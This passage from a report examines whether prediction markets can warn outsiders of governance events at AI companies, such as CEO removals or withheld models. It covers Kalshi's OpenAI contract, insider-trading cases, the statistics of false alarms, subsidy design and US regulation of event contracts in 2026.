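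Detecting errors in how traders price leaders' departures would take a fairly large sample. If traders priced departures at 11% when the true risk was 20%, researchers would need about 110 leaders at that price, whose departures were independent, to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. Several contracts on one leader would not count separately, since a single resignation can settle them all. Nechepurenko's data contain 17,425 settled contracts on corporate news of every kind, but only 1,711 had at least $50,000 in trading.

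Forecasters who don't trade could fill some of the gaps. Researchers could ask them and AI systems about every leader on the list on the same dates, without showing them the market price. An AI system could make forecasts for hundreds of leaders every month, including those no market covers.

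## Using markets to watch the governance of AI companies

Journalists, regulators and safety researchers who watch AI companies from outside might want early warning of a chief executive's removal, a change of directors, a decision to withhold a model on safety grounds, a merger or a regulator's investigation. A small group usually decides each of these in private, and market prices have given the least warning of events decided that way.

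### Which events traders can bet on

Kalshi has a contract on whether OpenAI will change its chief executive in 2026. The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare also displays it, under the title *Sam Altman replaced as OpenAI CEO this year?*, with a 20% chance in one copy and 16% in a later one. An interim successor counts, so a contract with the same wording would have settled as Yes during the 2023 crisis on the Friday that Mira Murati took over, regardless of what happened the following week.

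Solflare gives no date or trading volume for either price, and a monitor needs both. A price of 16% implies about a 3% chance of a change each month if the contract has six months left, but a 16% chance in the next month if it has only one. The drop from 20% to 16% may also reflect only the passage of time. A contract priced at 20% with a full year to run would fall to 16% after about two and a half months without any news, if the monthly chance of a change stayed constant.

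CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets and Regulation by Non-Enforcement* also cites exchange filings for contracts on whether one company will acquire another and whether a company will sell shares to the public. A US exchange can certify that a contract complies with the law and list it without prior approval, so a contract on an AI merger could appear soon after the first rumor.

Withheld models are harder to track with markets. Traders have bet on when OpenAI would release its products, and the price of a release-date contract should fall if the company holds a model back, but it also falls if the engineers are late. Suppose traders give a model a 70% chance of release by the end of a quarter, and the monitor guesses that one missed date in ten is due to safety concerns. The chance of a safety delay is then a tenth of the remaining 30%, or 3%, but no trader has bet on the one-in-ten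 figure.

The table suggests how a contract on each event could settle, and what its price would still leave out.

| Event | Public fact that could settle the contract | What the price would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive removed | The company names a new or interim chief | A loss of power without a change of title |
| Directors change | The company's list of directors on a fixed date | Whether the change shifts control of the board |
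| Model withheld on safety grounds | The company gives safety as its reason | Models that the company shelves quietly |
| Merger | The companies sign an agreement | Deals to hire a company's staff and license its technology |
| Investigation | A regulator's public notice or a court filing | Confidential inquiries |

A contract on the chief executive is a poor substitute for one on the board. New directors can give a chief executive's critics a majority months before any dismissal, but the OpenAI contract doesn't pay out when that happens. A contract on Altman's return to OpenAI's board did trade in 2023, but too thinly for its price to be a reliable guide.

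### The people who may not trade

Kalshi's rules for the OpenAI contract bar "Persons who hold any material, non-public information on the Underlying", meaning anyone who knows something important about the event that isn't public. They also bar employees of OpenAI and Bloomberg, the two organizations whose statements settle the contract. This excludes all OpenAI staff, even those who know nothing about the board. Outside directors, investors and employees of partner companies may trade only if they have no material non-public information.

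The current rules would have barred everyone who knew in advance about Altman's dismissal from trading on it. If everyone obeys the rules, the price can't reflect a secret decision until it becomes public, so this contract can warn a monitor of a secret dismissal only if somebody breaks them.

A market that only reacts to news can still be useful when trouble builds up in public, as it did before Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential race. At an AI company, for example, outsiders might notice that senior staff are leaving.

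Kalshi's definition of insider trading also covers people who can influence the outcome, according to Front Office Sports' *Kalshi Bans, Fines 2 Traders Who Bet on Inside Information*. A director with a deciding vote who traded on the result would break the rule both by having inside information and by having influence over the outcome. Kalshi has enforced the rule in small cases. Willkie's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026) describes a political candidate who appeared to bet on his own candidacy. Kalshi took back $246.36, fined him $2,000 and suspended him for five years. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi also suspended a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast for two years and fined him $20,000 over about $4,000 in trades.

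The candidate and the editor were both fairly easy to catch. Videos of the candidate's trades had appeared on social media, and the editor's bets had "near-perfect" success. A director who placed one bet through a friend would leave no such videos or pattern of winning bets.

### Leaks from AI organizations

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman and the heads of other leading AI companies signed it. On 20 May, ten days before the statement came out, a Manifold user opened three markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

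Traders without inside knowledge quickly pushed the May price down from its initial 50% to 10%. People who had seen or heard about the statement then began buying Yes, and by 23 May at least one of them knew the signatories and the release date. The center asked the market's creator to delete the market. He sold his shares and asked Manifold about deletion, but the company had no policy of removing markets to protect secrets and did not know which organization was involved.

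The price then stayed near 50% for days. Some insiders had agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying cheap shares. Others filled the comments with jokes, which convinced some users that the high price was a joke too. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure somebody had inside information. On 29 May he still gave only a 55% chance of a statement by the end of the month, compared with 90% to 95% for the later deadlines. He bet against the May deadline and lost when the statement came out the next day.

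A careful observer could therefore infer that a statement was coming, but not exactly when. Several people with confidential information traded for points, which weakens the assumption that people keep valuable secrets off play-money sites. Early purchases worth about $3 were enough to move the price.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting *Wired*, reports that OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information in connection with Polymarket and similar sites. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, disclosed the dismissal in a message to staff. A spokesperson said that company policy forbids employees to use confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades, so outsiders can't check whether the trades moved a price.

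The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events in 60 accounts since 2023, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets*. Thirteen new accounts staked $309,486 before the launch of OpenAI's web browser, more than traders had bet on Altman's return by the time his agreement with the company became public. The timing is suspicious, but product launches also attract gamblers who follow rumors, so this list is as hard to judge as the list of suspicious Nvidia accounts.

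Leaks about launches are probably more common than leaks about dismissals, because far more people know a launch date. They may also be easier to see in the price. Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that in standard economic models, a lone insider buys slowly to avoid notice, so the price moves gradually. When several insiders know the same secret, they race each other and the price jumps. The Manifold insiders were an exception because they could talk to each other, so they behaved more like one patient buyer.

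Prediction markets have courted insiders by arguing that their bets provide a "signal", as Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* puts it. That signal is likely to be strongest on product launches, which matter least for monitoring AI governance.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a monitor treats a ten-point jump in the price of a chief executive's departure as an alarm. Let r be the share of months in which a departure happens, h the share of departures that follow a jump, and f the share of other months that also contain one. After a jump, the chance of a departure is

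P = rh/(rh + (1 − r)f).

If r is 2%, h is 30% and f is 2%, about 23% of alarms would be correct. In 1,000 months of watching companies, there would be 20 departures, six of them after a jump. The other 980 months would contain about 20 jumps, so the monitor would get about 26 alarms, six of them correct.

| Months with a departure (r) | Departures that follow a jump (h) | Other months with a jump (f) | Chance of a departure after a jump |
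|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 2% | 23% |
| 2% | 60% | 2% | 38% |
| 2% | 30% | 1% | 38% |
| 2% | 30% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 30% | 2% | 7% |
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 63% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI companies. A 2% monthly risk adds up to about 22% over a year. That is close to the 20% price on OpenAI's chief executive, if that price dates from January, but it is high for a company with no sign of trouble. The last row could describe a company already in a public crisis, although jumps would then be more common in the other months too.

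Halving the false alarms helps as much as doubling the share of departures that follow a jump, and is probably easier. A monitor could ignore jumps that reverse within a day or that come from a single small trade, but it would then react later and miss a few real warnings.

Whether 23% is high enough depends on what the monitor does next. If a round of phone calls costs $2,000 in staff time and is worth $20,000 when a departure is coming, the calls are worth making whenever the chance of a departure is above 10%. Every row of the table except the one at 7% is above that threshold. Publishing a story that the chief executive is about to leave would need much stronger evidence.

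Under the first row's assumptions, someone watching ten companies would get about three alarms a year, and on average fewer than one would be correct. About 1.7 of the 2.4 departures a year would come without an alarm.

### Better contracts for a monitor

A set of contracts with different deadlines would make an alarm easier to interpret. Suppose a chief executive's departure is priced at 3 cents within a month, 8 cents within three months and 20 cents within a year. After a rumor, the prices rise to 13, 16 and 27 cents. The one-month price has risen by 10 cents, but someone who watched only the one-year contract would see a 7-cent rise and no alarm.

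The three prices together also indicate when traders expect trouble. The implied chance that a chief executive who survives the first month will leave in the next two has fallen from about 5% to 3%, so all the extra risk is in the coming month. That would be a reason to find out when the board next meets. The prices would not reliably forecast the date, however, since Fan and colleagues found that prices contained little information about timing when traders thought an event unlikely.

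Settlement of a contract about a company should not depend only on what the company says. OpenAI is one of the two sources used to settle the contract about it, and a company in a crisis can delay an announcement or call a dismissal a leave of absence. A better rule would state how long a leave must last to count and what happens if a company appoints two chief executives. It would also name a small panel, barred from trading, to decide disputes and publish its reasons.

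The panel should not have to guess why a company withheld a model. The contract could require a public statement that safety was the reason, but its price would then not account for models the company withheld without explanation.

Most of these contracts would attract little trading, so a foundation or university might have to subsidize them. One method is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, a formula that always quotes a price and, as Nechepurenko notes, limits the sponsor's loss. Raising the price from p to p′ costs a buyer

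b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)),

where the sponsor chooses b, which determines how much money it takes to move the price. If the contract starts at 5% and the event happens, the sponsor can lose at most −b × ln(0.05), or about 3b.

With b at $10,000, the sponsor risks about $30,000 if the event happens and $513 if it doesn't. That is affordable, but anyone could set off the alarm by spending about $1,100 to raise the price from 5% to 15%. In the five-point moves that Ibrahim and Zaki studied, one-sided trading typically came to $22,000. For the jump from 5% to 15% to cost that much, b would have to be nearly $200,000, and the sponsor could lose almost $600,000.

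A subsidy also increases the reward for leaking, because the sponsor offers money to whoever knows the answer. The sponsor could instead pay a fixed group of forecasters outside the company and score them on accuracy. These forecasters would rarely learn of a secret decision, but paying them would give insiders no new reason to reveal one.

Independent forecasters are also a good check on a price. Suppose forecasters who haven't seen the price become alarmed five times as often before a departure as at other times. If they become alarmed in the same month as a price jump, the chance of a departure rises from 23% to about 60%. Their alarm would add nothing if they were only reacting to the jump. For the same reason, a second exchange where traders copy the first exchange's prices provides little confirmation.

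If the company is listed, a monitor can also check its share price. A sharp fall at the same time as a jump in the prediction market price suggests that investors have heard bad news, but not necessarily about the chief executive. For a private company, reports from staff, investors and partners matter more.

### Rumors, leaks and false comfort

Under the assumptions behind the 23% figure, about three in four alarms are false, and a false alarm can do damage if it reaches the news. Employees may look for other jobs, customers may postpone purchases, and lenders may ask for better terms. An undecided board might even conclude that its chief executive had lost everyone's confidence. A monitor should therefore treat a jump in the price as a reason to ask questions, and any article that quotes the price should also give the usual rate of departures.

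Leaks also do a less visible kind of harm. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, objected to the Manifold market because an early leak could have forced the center to publish before its press materials were ready. The statement came out as planned, so the harm was small. But an organization that fears leaks will tell fewer people next time. If an AI company responded by excluding its safety staff or outside evaluators from a decision to release a model, a contract meant to help people watch the company would have weakened oversight of it.

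Cleary Gottlieb's *Betting on Company Information* warns that employees' bets can signal non-public information even though no company shares change hands. A competitor could notice an unusual bet and guess that a merger or launch was close. An employee who knew of a serious hazard would also have a financial reason to stay quiet until they had finished betting.

Low prices can also mislead. In the example with a 23% alarm, a month without a jump lowers the chance of a departure only from 2% to 1.4%, because 70% of departures come without one. A monitor who stopped talking to employees because the price was steady would lose far more information than the price provides. Headlines that cite market prices as evidence of little risk deserve the same caution, particularly when the contract covers only one of the ways control of a company can change.

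### US rules in December 2026

The law on event contracts about companies is unsettled. Exchanges such as Kalshi list them as swaps, a broad class of derivatives that the CFTC oversees. Some may instead be security-based swaps, which fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the CFTC and SEC's *Joint Request for Comment on Further Definition of “Swap” and “Security-Based Swap”* (2026), the test is whether the event concerns a single issuer of securities and "directly affects" its financial statements, condition or obligations. In June the two agencies asked the public whether that phrase needed clarifying.

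Whether contracts on AI companies count as security-based swaps could decide who may trade them. According to Davis Polk's *SEC and CFTC consider updating derivatives classification rules for innovative financial products*, sellers may offer a security-based swap to ordinary customers only with a registration statement and on a national securities exchange. If the contracts fall into this category, they could disappear from the sites that list them now or move to a stock exchange with stricter rules.

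The CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that contracts on product releases, acquisitions and share offerings are probably securities. It reads "directly" as referring to how close the connection is, not how large the effect is. Contracts on private companies that have issued shares or bonds also count, so those on OpenAI would not be exempt.

A merger easily meets that test. A dismissal might, since the company may have to pay severance, but the opening of an investigation has a less certain effect on the company's accounts. Under the article's argument, a bet on a basketball game could also be a security if a company owns the team. The article accepts this consequence, but regulators may prefer a narrower reading because of it.

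The SEC has already let one exchange list similar products as securities. In October it cleared Cboe to offer yes-or-no options, each paying $1, on figures reported by 23 companies, according to Tupikova (2026), in *SEC Approves Cboe Binary Options on 23 Companies' KPIs*. These options cover business results rather than leadership, so their approval doesn't settle how the law treats a contract on a chief executive.

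CFTC staff have also told exchanges to avoid contracts whose outcome a single person can easily manipulate. Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that the advice applies beyond sports. A chief executive can settle the OpenAI contract alone by resigning, but would lose the job. Delaying a model's release to win a bet could require a much smaller sacrifice. In September the agency gave a similar warning about bets on whether a person will say certain words or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*.

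On 4 December the CFTC approved a final rule on contracts involving activities listed in the law, as Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports. Those activities include war, terrorism and assassination, so the rule should matter little for contracts on mergers and dismissals. The list also includes unlawful activity, which might raise questions about a contract on criminal charges against an AI company.

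Fraud rules already apply to some insider bets. The CFTC's enforcement advisory treated the candidate's trades on his own race as a possible breach of its rules against fraud and manipulation, and also covered the misuse of an employer's secrets. The SEC is also watching the markets for insider trading, according to *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026). But the CFTC's power depends partly on whether courts accept event contracts as swaps, as lawyers from Debevoise argue in Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement*. Whether the contracts are swaps is also a central question in Gannon Van Dyke's trial.

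In October the CFTC proposed rules to confirm its "exclusive jurisdiction" over contracts on sports, politics and culture, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. *State Attorneys General Urge CFTC to Withdraw Swap Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of 43 states and the District of Columbia have asked the CFTC to withdraw its proposal to treat event contracts as swaps.

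A new reporting rule that takes effect on 29 January 2027 will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Regulators could then check more quickly whether a trader whose buying caused a sudden jump in price works for the company, but an outside monitor would still see only the price.
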